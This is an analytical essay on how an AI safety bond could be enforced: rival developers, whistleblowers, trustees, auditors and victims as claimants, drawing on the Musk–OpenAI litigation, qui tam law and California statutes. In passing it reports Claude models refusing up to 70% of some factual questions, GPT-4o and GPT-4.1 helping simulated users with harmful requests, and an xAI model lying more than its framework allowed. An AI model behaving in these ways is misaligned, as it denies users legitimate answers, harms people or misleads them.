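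On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains that he had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury decided he had known about the conduct as early as 2021. His lawyers said they would appeal. Nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI broke its promise, a question the judge had called a "toss-up" in 2025. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the verdict also left a separate antitrust claim unresolved.

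OpenAI argued that Musk waited to sue until he had a competing company. If so, a rival may ignore a broken promise until enforcing it becomes useful, while the unsafe model stays on sale. Giving a backup the right to claim the bond after 90 days would shorten that wait.

Musk's lawsuit uncovered hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and notes, including one from 2017 in which Brockman wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". A small charity could hardly have paid for the years of litigation it took to obtain them.

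The case could have ended in a private settlement. The Ringer (2026) mentions reports that Musk contacted OpenAI's founders about settling two days before the trial. Brockman rebuffed him, and Musk replied that the two founders would soon be "the most hated men in America". In another case, Musk's company sued Apple and OpenAI, then settled with Apple. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the judge would not let OpenAI see the terms. If a rival settled a bond claim confidentially, the trustee might not know what the rival had received.

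Rich rivals can also afford weak claims. A judge twice threw out xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, and OpenAI has asked for more than $1 million in legal costs. Its lawyers say xAI "sued OpenAI first and looked for evidence later." *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* (Blumberg) reports that xAI plans to appeal. Becker and Stigler's rule that losing plaintiffs repay the defendant would do little to restrain a company of xAI's size. Even if a lawsuit cost $20 million, it might be a cheap way to distract a competitor before a product launch or a share sale.

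### What one developer can find out about another

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for safety problems. Each gave the other access with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

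A rival with ordinary paid access and a few engineers could easily check a trigger based on how a model behaves, such as xAI's limit on how often a model may lie. But a rival would find poor security, or secret internal use of an unreleased model, almost as hard to detect as a charity would.

The rival also needs permission to run some of these tests. Around the time of the exchange, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. A developer facing the loss of $500 million might restrict that access too, so a rival would need the same guarantee of access as a research fund.

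Rivals also learn from each other's former employees. An engineer who moves to a rival may know that her old team skipped a test, but her confidentiality agreement will usually stop her from telling her new employer. A rival that hired people to get such information could face a lawsuit like xAI's. The contract's exception to confidentiality agreements should therefore cover former employees too.

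### How a rival could provoke a breach

Business gains make provoking a breach more tempting. In the earlier example, a beneficiary with the full share could spend $10 million to make a breach five percentage points more likely and expect to gain $4 million. If the beneficiary were a rival that would also make $1 billion of profit from new customers after a successful claim, its expected gain would be $34 million. With no share of the bond, the rival would still expect to gain $19 million, so paying the money to someone else does not make it a safe claimant.

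A rival can provoke a breach without bribing anyone, by launching a competing model. Suppose a developer needs another month to finish its safeguards. Waiting would cost it $200 million in profit, and if it deployed early it would expect to forfeit $300 million, so it waits. Then the rival launches its model. The developer now loses more customers with each week of delay, and the cost of waiting rises to $400 million. It deploys early, and the rival claims the bond.

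No contract could sensibly forbid the rival from launching its own product. The developer might ask for an exception, like the one Anthropic added to its policy in 2026, for cases where a competitor has already released a comparable model. But any competitor could then cancel the safety promise by releasing an unsafe model first. A larger bond would work better. With a $700 million bond, the expected forfeiture would be $420 million, and the developer would still wait.

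A rival could also pay its researchers to break the developer's safeguards and then argue that they were inadequate. This would be useful if it found a real weakness before a terrorist did. But almost any safeguard fails against enough effort, and a rival with $500 million at stake would try very hard. The contract should define how hard a safeguard must be to break, and it could give the developer a few days to fix a weakness before the rival may claim the bond. The smaller payment for a warning would then reward the rival for reporting the flaw at once.

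### When every developer has posted a bond

If all the large developers posted bonds and named each other as claimants, they might behave like the finance ministers. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have each posted $500 million and would replace the money after a forfeiture. They reach an unspoken truce not to claim against each other. If one breaks the truce, both will claim after every later breach.

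With the full share, breaking the truce is profitable. OpenAI would gain an expected $280 million from its first claim. After that, it would lose $320 million each time Anthropic claimed against it and gain $280 million each time it claimed against Anthropic. If each company breached in one year out of five, OpenAI would lose an average of only $8 million a year from these later claims, which is equivalent to losing $80 million today at a 10% annual discount rate.

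A smaller share changes the result, because each company still loses its whole bond but collects only part of the other's.

| Claimant's share | Gain from the first claim | Average yearly cost afterwards | The truce holds if each company's yearly chance of a breach is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $280 million | $8 million | 70% |
| 50% | $130 million | $38 million | 7% |
| 20% | $40 million | $56 million | 1.4% |

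At a 20% share, companies that expected to breach only once in 70 years would still prefer to stay silent. Italy was in a similar position, since it could expect to receive just over a third of Germany's fine but would have paid all of its own.

Even a full share does not end the truce if each company already has proof of a breach by the other. OpenAI would then face an immediate counterclaim if it filed a claim, and would expect to win $280 million and lose $320 million. Real developers could end up in this position quite easily, because many safety policies leave room for dispute. When Musk's suit against OpenAI was heading for trial, for example, xAI had already released a model that lied more often than xAI's own framework allowed. If xAI and OpenAI had both posted bonds on their promises, OpenAI could have answered Musk's claim with one of its own.

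Personal hostility might break a truce between AI companies more often than one between finance ministries. Elon Musk did sue OpenAI, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, on how much the future of AI depends on a few powerful people "and their personal rivalries". Enforcement by a rival is therefore possible but hard to predict. A developer could feel safe if its competitors are friendly, but might face a claim over every late report if one of them is a bitter enemy.

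A company without a bond would have no counterclaim to fear. But it might also be the company least willing to make safety promises, and a developer considering a bond could reasonably object to its collecting money from competitors that had made them. Developers would object less to a smaller company that makes safety tools, or to a cloud provider without its own large model, but either might want the developer as a customer and so be reluctant to enforce.

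### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed that each would forfeit $500 million for releasing a model before it met a common standard, they would be agreeing to limit what they sell, and a customer or a smaller competitor might sue.

Good intentions would not be enough to defend the agreement. An American engineers' society forbade its members to discuss prices with a client before the client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. A safety bond has a better defence, since it would leave developers free to compete on price and quality once their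 models met the standard. Courts generally judge safety standards of this kind under the rule of reason.

Courts are less forgiving when companies use a standard to shut out a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to the steel makers. Rival developers that helped write a bond's trigger could likewise choose a test that their own models passed and a competitor's failed.

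Separate contracts would be safer than a joint one. Each developer could sign with the trustee alone and promise to follow its own published policy, and an outside body could choose the claimant. The companies would then have no agreement with each other about what to release or when.

A claim also gives the rival a reason to see confidential material, such as test results for unreleased models, launch dates and security plans. Competitors that know each other's plans may compete less. In Musk's case, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the court that OpenAI would stop sharing confidential information with investors that took active stakes in competitors, so it is very unlikely to share that information with the competitors themselves. The usual solution is to show the evidence only to outside lawyers and experts, but then the rival's own engineers, whose expertise was one reason for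 choosing a rival, cannot examine it.

Antitrust law might not prevent side deals. In the drug cases, the payment kept a cheaper product off the market, so customers paid more. If a developer pays a rival not to claim the bond, its unsafe model stays on sale and customers have more choice, at least for a while. Many of the people the model might harm will not be customers of either company. A truce would be even harder to challenge, because American antitrust law generally allows companies to stay silent if each decides to do so on its own, without an agreement.

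## Should the party that claims be the party that is paid?

Governments, research funds, charities and rivals all have some reason to ignore a breach or to misuse a claim. A bond contract can rely on them less by giving one party the right to claim and another the money.

The $500 million contract need not rely on the recipient to make a claim. A separate claimant, such as a whistleblower or a watchdog group, could bring the case for 30% of the award. The trustee could have a duty to bring it for a fixed fee. Or the trustee could pay out on a set date, without anyone making a claim, unless the developer proved it had kept its promise.

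The table compares these designs with the simplest, in which the beneficiary claims. As before, a claim costs $20 million and succeeds 60% of the time, and spending $10 million to provoke a breach raises its probability by five percentage points. For automatic payment, suppose 90% of breaches end in forfeiture, because the developer has to supply the proof.

| Design | Expected gain from claiming | Least the claimant accepts for silence | Beneficiary's gain from provoking a breach |
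|---|---|---|---|
| The beneficiary claims | $280 million | $280 million | $4 million |
| A separate claimant gets 30% | $70 million | $70 million | $0.5 million |
| A paid trustee must claim | Only the fee | Depends on its liability | $5 million |
| Payment is automatic | No claim | No claimant, but an auditor might sell a certificate | $12.5 million |

A separate claimant has a good reason to act but is cheap to buy off. The last column implies that the more reliably a breach leads to payment, the more the beneficiary gains by causing one. But a beneficiary with no part in enforcement doesn't need to know in advance that it will be paid, so the trustee can choose it by lottery after the ruling. A lottery left nobody watching the developer when the beneficiary also had to claim, but here the separate claimant does that.

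### Whistleblowers who sue for the government

The main American model for a separate claimant is the False Claims Act, which dates from 1863. It lets a private person bring a suit, called a qui tam suit, against a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of what the government recovers. Under the U.S. Code, the whistleblower gets 15% to 25% if the government takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it does not. A losing defendant also pays the whistleblower's legal fees.

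On a $500 million forfeiture, a 15% share would be $75 million. If the government's lawyers handled the case and had a 60% chance of winning, the expected payment to an engineer who reported a breach would be $45 million. She might never work for an AI developer again, but few engineers would lose that much in pay. A share far too small to persuade an investor with billions of dollars in the developer to report a breach can be ample for one employee, who may also be the only person with the evidence.

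Several of the Act's rules deal with problems that a bond would have:

- The whistleblower files in secret and gives the government her evidence. It has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over.
- She cannot drop the suit unless the court and the Attorney General consent in writing and give their reasons.
- A court can cut her share if she planned and initiated the fraud, and she gets nothing if she is convicted for her part in it.
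- If the government leaves the case to her and she loses, she may have to pay the defendant's legal fees, but only if her claim was clearly frivolous or meant to harass.
- An employer that punishes her for the suit owes her reinstatement and twice her lost pay.

Because consent is required, a company can't easily buy off a whistleblower who has filed, but it could pay her before she files. In 1995 a federal appeals court refused to enforce such a deal against a former employee of Northrop, a defence contractor, because the government had not known about his allegations when he signed. Without that rule, companies could have bought silence when it was most valuable to them, before the government knew of the allegations.

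Courts generally dismiss a suit that repeats allegations from the news or a federal report, unless the person suing was an original source. This rule stops people from copying newspaper stories into lawsuits, but it would suit a bond badly because it could also shut out a group like the Midas Project, which works from published documents.

In the year to September 2025, whistleblower suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Both the total and the number of new whistleblower suits, 1,297, were records.

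The fiscal 2025 total includes about $2.3 billion from suits the government had declined to take over, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* (2026). TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* reports that the total includes a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug maker Janssen, which had appealed and paid nothing. Without that case, the declined suits brought in about $0.7 billion, which seems to be weaker evidence that private claimants can win large cases alone.

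The government can also end a suit that it has declined to join. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. She reported her concerns about the trial to the Food and Drug Administration, and her employer fired her the same day. In 2021 she sued on the government's behalf. The government declined to join, but later asked the court to dismiss the case because it thought her claims were weak, burdensome and at odds with its public-health policy. A federal appeals court upheld that dismissal and the dismissal of her retaliation claim in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026).

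The government may well have been right about her case. But if a whistleblower sued in the government's name to claim a safety bond, an administration that wanted the developer to succeed could end the suit for reasons of AI policy. A bond contract should therefore give the claimant the right to sue in her own name.

That would also avoid a constitutional dispute. Some defendants argue that people who sue for the United States exercise executive power although the President neither appoints nor controls them. A Florida judge accepted part of this argument in 2024. Judge Branch's opinion in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* (2026) reversed that decision on 1 September. It held that a whistleblower isn't a federal officer because her role ends with the case, she receives at most one payment, and the role cannot pass to a replacement.

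*What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered* (Chenery, 2026) notes that every other appeals court to consider that question has agreed. But Branch's court sent two further arguments about presidential power back to the Florida judge. According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, three Supreme Court justices said in 2023 that there were substantial arguments against these suits, though in May 2026 the Court declined to hear a challenge. Another challenge is pending in the Fifth Circuit. A third, in Janssen's appeal, is on hold because the court sent the parties to mediation.

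### What happens when the state takes a share

Several American states take part of any punitive damages, the extra money that a court awards a victim to punish the defendant. FindLaw lists eight that introduced such a rule in the mid-1980s, most of them taking between 50% and 75%. The victim is like a claimant who receives a share of a forfeited bond, and the state is like the beneficiary.

Daughety and Reinganum (2003), in *Found Money?*, modelled how these laws affect bargaining. They found that settlements become smaller and trials rarer, because both sides try to avoid the state's share. The state's revenue therefore peaks at a certain share, above which it loses more from having fewer trials than it gains from taking a larger share. They also found that the laws need not deter victims from suing.

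A bond example shows why trials become rarer even when the claimant doesn't know how strong its case is. Suppose the developer has a 90% chance of losing in a quarter of cases and a 30% chance in the rest. The developer knows which kind of case it faces, but the claimant doesn't and makes a single demand. A developer with a weak defence will pay up to $470 million to settle, while one with a strong defence will pay up to $170 million.

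A claimant with the full share does best by demanding $470 million, which yields $215 million on average, and three quarters of cases end in a ruling. With a 20% share, a ruling is worth much less to the claimant, so the same demand yields only $125 million on average. The claimant therefore asks for $170 million, and the developer always agrees. As a result, no case reaches a ruling, the beneficiary gets nothing, and a developer that almost certainly broke its promise saves $300 million.

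In *Split-Awards and Disputes*, Landeo, Nikitin and Babcock (2007) had volunteers bargain as plaintiffs and defendants in a laboratory. When the state took a share of the award, pairs settled more often and defendants lost less. In their theory, a company that expects to lose less also spends less on preventing accidents, which for a safety bond would mean weaker safeguards.

The parties can even settle after a verdict to avoid paying the state. *Uncle Sam and the Partitioning Punitive Problem* argues that such settlements make these laws easy to evade. In *Patton v. Target* (2010), for example, Oregon's Supreme Court held that state law did not stop the two sides from settling after a jury awarded punitive damages but before the judge entered judgment. A trustee that must pay out after every ruling would prevent this evasion.

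The False Claims Act avoids much of this problem because the government receives its share of settlements as well as judgments. A bond could use the same rule. A claimant with a 30% share will accept $70 million to stay silent if it may keep all of it. If it had to pass on 70% of any settlement to the beneficiary, it would need at least $233 million from the developer to keep the same amount. The developer would still pay to settle, but it would pay more than three times as much.

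### How California's share disappears

Such a rule works only if the parties cannot disguise the money. California has two laws that show how they do it.

Since 2004, the Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) has let employees sue employers for labour-law penalties that the state could have collected. Originally the state took 75% of the penalties and the employees took 25%. Employees usually also sue for unpaid wages, and the state gets none of those. An employer willing to pay $10 million doesn't much care what the payment is called, but under the original split, the employees and their lawyers lose $750,000 to the state if $1 million of it is called penalties instead of wages.

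In 2010 a California appeals court upheld a settlement with the retailer Nordstrom that assigned nothing to penalties. In 2016 Uber agreed to pay its drivers up to $100 million, including $1 million for penalties. The state's labour agency told the court that the penalties could have exceeded $1 billion, and the judge rejected the deal.

A law passed that year required the parties to send every proposed settlement to the agency when they submitted it to the court. Over two fiscal years, the agency's staff graded 1,546 settlements on how well they protected the state and the workers, and gave 75% a fail or a marginal pass. The agency reported these grades in a request for more staff, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but the Uber case suggests the problem was real.

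In 2024 California raised the employees' share to 35%, which slightly reduces the gain from relabelling. The same reform capped penalties at 15% or 30% of the usual maximum for employers that take reasonable steps to comply, and generally let employees sue only over kinds of violation they had suffered themselves. These changes addressed employers' complaints about weak claims more than they protected the state's share.

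Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Anyone may sue a business that fails to warn, after giving 60 days' notice, if public prosecutors don't act. The state gets 75% of the penalties but none of the lawyers' fees. The attorney general counted 829 private settlements in 2018, in which businesses paid about $35 million. More than three quarters of that went to lawyers' fees and costs, so the state can't have received much more than $6 million.

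Claimants also used to accept "payments in lieu of penalties", often to fund their own projects. Under rules that took effect in 2016, these payments should not exceed the state's share of the penalty. A 2001 reform had already required claimants to show the attorney general some evidence before suing, and required judges to check whether the fees and penalties in a settlement were reasonable. But a claimant can settle with a business during the notice period without filing a suit, and no judge reviews those settlements.

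A safety bond's contract should therefore define the shared money as anything of value that passes from the developer to the claimant, including legal fees, grants, computing time and licences. The claimant could recover its actual legal costs from the trustee, which has no reason to inflate them.

### School boards that can object to cancelled bail

North Carolina lets the beneficiary of forfeited bail defend its money, even though someone else starts the case. When a defendant misses a court date, the court orders the bail forfeited, and the state constitution sends the net proceeds to the county's public schools. The bail agent who guaranteed the money then has 150 days to ask the court to set the forfeiture aside for a reason listed in state law, such as the defendant's death or surrender.

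The district attorney and the school board's lawyer each have 20 days to object. If either objects, a judge holds a hearing. Otherwise, the court clerk must cancel the forfeiture, even if the reason for doing so is poor.

Neither the courts nor the school boards seem to publish a statewide count of objections, so it is hard to tell how often the boards use this right or how often they win. Some boards have appealed when judges cancelled forfeitures for reasons not on the list, and the state's Court of Appeals has repeatedly reinstated the forfeitures. Those appeals probably overstate the boards' general success, because a board that appeals has already hired a lawyer and picked a good case. A board may not find it worthwhile to pay a lawyer to read the file for a $2,000 bail bond.

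With $500 million at stake, a beneficiary would read the file, but one that depended on the developer might still stay silent. The contract should therefore reverse North Carolina's default and require the trustee to keep the bond, even if nobody objects, until the developer shows a valid reason for its return.

### A bounty for the first person to report

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a much larger role for private claimants. In his fine-insured bounty system, everyone carries insurance that pays the fine if they commit a crime, and a private bounty hunter who proves the crime collects a reward. Becker and Stigler's enforcers also kept the fines, but Hanson adds an insurer, which has its own reason to prevent the crime.

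Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* proposes enormous fines for developing prohibited AI, with the whole fine going to whoever exposes the violation first. Developers would have to carry insurance, and the insurers would audit them.

The insurer would fill a gap in the bond because it loses money when a breach occurs, whereas a bounty hunter earns nothing until there is one. If the chance of a breach is 2% a year and 60% of claims succeed, insuring $500 million costs at least $6 million a year. If an audit found that the chance had doubled, the price would rise by another $6 million, which the developer would have to pay before anything went wrong. After a breach, however, the insurer would want to keep it secret as much as the developer does, and could help pay to do so. The insurance would also have to leave the developer with part of the loss, because a fully insured developer would have less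 reason to keep its promise.

Giving the whole award to the first claimant creates another way to cheat. An earlier essay, *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, notes that an offender who turned himself in would pay the fine to himself. A developer that had broken its promise could likewise ask a friendly company to file first, collect the $500 million and quietly give it back. If the claimant's share were 30% and the rest went to a charity, the developer could recover only $150 million this way. This is a strong reason to give most of the award to someone other than the claimant whenever anyone may claim.

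False accusations are a serious danger. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* lists false tips among the system's problems. An engineer who could win $500 million might delete a test record and then report that it was missing. The site also suggests leaving the definition of an offence "a little fuzzy", which might discourage developers from going up to the limit but would also encourage claims against developers that had stayed well within it.

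The site treats distrust inside AI companies as an advantage, because secrecy becomes harder when any colleague might be collecting evidence. But companies need their staff to talk about problems. If an engineer writes a memo saying that a safeguard looks weak, her manager should pass it to everyone who could fix it. If the memo might be worth $500 million to any of its readers, he may keep it to himself or tell her not to put such concerns in writing. The contract could reduce this risk by excusing any weakness that the developer records and fixes before deployment.

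### A trustee with a duty to claim

A trustee that must bring every plausible claim doesn't need a share of the money. Corporate bonds in the United States already use such trustees, usually banks, to protect the investors who lend to a company. Before a default, the bank has to do little more than what the contract lists. After one, federal law requires it to use its powers as a prudent person would. Even then, it can usually insist that the investors cover its costs before it sues.

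The trustee of a safety bond would probably do nothing until somebody reported a breach, because it earns the same fee whether or not it looks for one. The contract should specify exactly what obliges the trustee to act, such as an auditor's adverse report or a sworn statement from an employee. It should also set aside $20 million in advance to pay for a legal case.

The bank would risk more than its fee by taking a bribe. If it dropped a good claim, the beneficiary could sue it for an award with an expected value of $300 million. But the developer could bribe just the officer in charge of the account, who risks only a job and perhaps a prison sentence, and who might hide a report for a few million dollars. Sending every report to the adjudicator and the trustee at the same time would make hiding one much harder.

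### Payment unless the developer proves compliance

In the earlier example, secrecy cut a claimant's chance of success to 3%, so a breach cost the developer an expected $15 million. Suppose instead that the trustee pays out every 1 March unless an auditor with full access certifies that the developer kept its promise. Missing records would then hurt the developer instead of protecting it. If the auditor catches 70% of breaches, the expected cost rises to $350 million.

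Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post a bond before they mine, and they get it back only after showing the regulator that they have restored the land. They must advertise their request for the bond's return in a local newspaper, and people affected by the mine may object. The money doesn't move automatically, but the company has to prove its case.

The obvious drawback is that an innocent developer may lose its money through a late report or an auditor's mistake. If that happened 1% of the time, the developer would lose an average of $5 million a year. A 30-day period for correcting errors would prevent many such losses, and an appeal to the adjudicator could prevent others.

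A developer in breach would also be tempted to bribe the auditor instead of the claimant, and would pay up to $500 million for a false certificate. An auditor that wants the contract again next year may be lenient even without a bribe. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors falsely reported pollution just below the legal limit. The experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

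This is encouraging for a bond, because the trustee could choose, pay and check the auditor in the same way. But judging whether a model's safeguards are adequate is harder than checking a smoke reading against a limit, and two honest auditors may disagree. Few firms can judge a frontier model, and most of them need the developers' cooperation for their other work.

### Paying the people who were harmed

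*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a bond for AI agents that goes to the victims. People whom an agent affects pay either to authorise it or to stop it, and the company that runs the agent puts a bond in escrow. If the agent runs and a verifier finds that it has done harm, the company forfeits the bond. The paper calls the bond "burned", but the whole sum goes to people who suffered harm and had paid to stop the agent.

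The design separates facts from judgements. Special hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computing it used, but an audit or something like a court has to decide whether the model did harm. Anyone can challenge that finding and appeal to a slower, more trusted process. With a safety bond, the trustee could likewise check automatically whether a report had arrived or a banned model had run, and leave only the disputed judgements to the adjudicator.

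Victims are appealing beneficiaries because they have a real loss and a strong reason to claim. But the total payment equals the bond, whatever the harm. If an agent covered by a $500 million bond did $10,000 of damage to a single objector, the objector would receive the full $500 million. People could then profit by provoking a small injury to themselves. Capping each victim's payment at their loss would fix this, as long as someone else received the remainder.

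Victims who never objected get nothing, so people who fear harm have a reason to make a token payment against the agent. The voting rule gives many small payments a lot of weight because it adds up the square roots of the payments on each side and squares the total. Ten objectors paying 1 each score 100, the same as five supporters paying 4 each.

Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm, for which they want a separate safety limit that no vote can override. They also require harm before any payment, whereas the $500 million bond is forfeited for missing safeguards even if nobody is hurt. A breach may therefore have no identifiable victims to pay.

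In return for the bond, their proposal caps a company's liability at the bond amount, as long as the company stays within the authorised limits. If an agent caused $5 billion of harm, a company with a $500 million bond would save $4.5 billion. This cap would persuade many developers to post a bond, but it could leave them with less to lose than they have now.

### Can a beneficiary sue on a contract it did not sign?

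A charity may want to enforce the bond itself if the chosen claimant does nothing. American courts distinguish between intended beneficiaries, who can sue, and incidental ones, who just happen to gain. If the developer and the trustee agree that forfeited money "shall go to the Malaria Fund, which may enforce this contract", the fund can sue, but no particular charity has much of a case if the contract says only "a suitable charity". In England, a 1999 statute similarly lets an outsider enforce a contract term if the contract identifies the outsider by name or description and either the contract says the outsider may enforce it or the term is meant to benefit the outsider.

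The party a contract is clearly meant to benefit cannot always sue to enforce it. American drug makers sign agreements with the federal government that limit what they charge certain clinics and hospitals. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a county running such clinics could not sue over alleged overcharging, because Congress had left enforcement to the government. If a law required developers to post bonds with a federal agency, a charity named in the bond might also be unable to sue.

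In the United States, the people who signed the contract can generally remove a beneficiary until it has accepted the contract at their request, relied on it or sued to enforce it. A developer could therefore replace a strict research fund with a friendly charity the week before a risky launch, if the trustee agreed. The safest solution is for the beneficiary to sign the contract on the first day. If a later lottery will choose the beneficiary, an independent organisation can sign on behalf of all the candidates.

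### Who has to approve a settlement?

A right to sue is of little use if the claimant has already settled. Judges must review settlements under PAGA, but the employee and the employer both want approval, so the judge may hear no argument against it. A judge rejected the Uber settlement partly because the state's agency explained what the state would be giving up.

Publishing settlements has the same limitation. California's attorney general posts Proposition 65 settlements online, so anyone can see how much the lawyers received, but a reader who dislikes the terms usually cannot stop the payment.

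A second claimant might object to a low settlement, if the law allows it. In *Turrieta v. Lyft* (2024), several drivers had separately sued Lyft under PAGA over the same alleged violations. One of them agreed to settle for $15 million, and two others thought the sum far too low. California's Supreme Court ruled that they had no right to intervene in her case or challenge the judgment. The False Claims Act also bars anyone except the government from joining a whistleblower's suit or filing another based on the same facts. These rules avoid duplicate lawsuits, but they let a company settle with whichever claimant asks for least.

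A private contract cannot order a judge to review a settlement, but it can bar the trustee from returning the bond without the adjudicator's approval and the beneficiary's consent. A claimant with a 30% share might want to settle, but the beneficiary would still expect $210 million from its 70% share if the case continued. The developer would have to pay both enough to settle, and their combined price would be $280 million, the same as for a beneficiary with the full share.

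The veto is worth much less if the beneficiary depends on the developer. A research fund that expects to lose $100 million in grants by refusing will accept $110 million instead of $210 million. Refusing a settlement may offend the developer less than suing it would. The contract could instead give the veto to an outside body that gets no money from either side.
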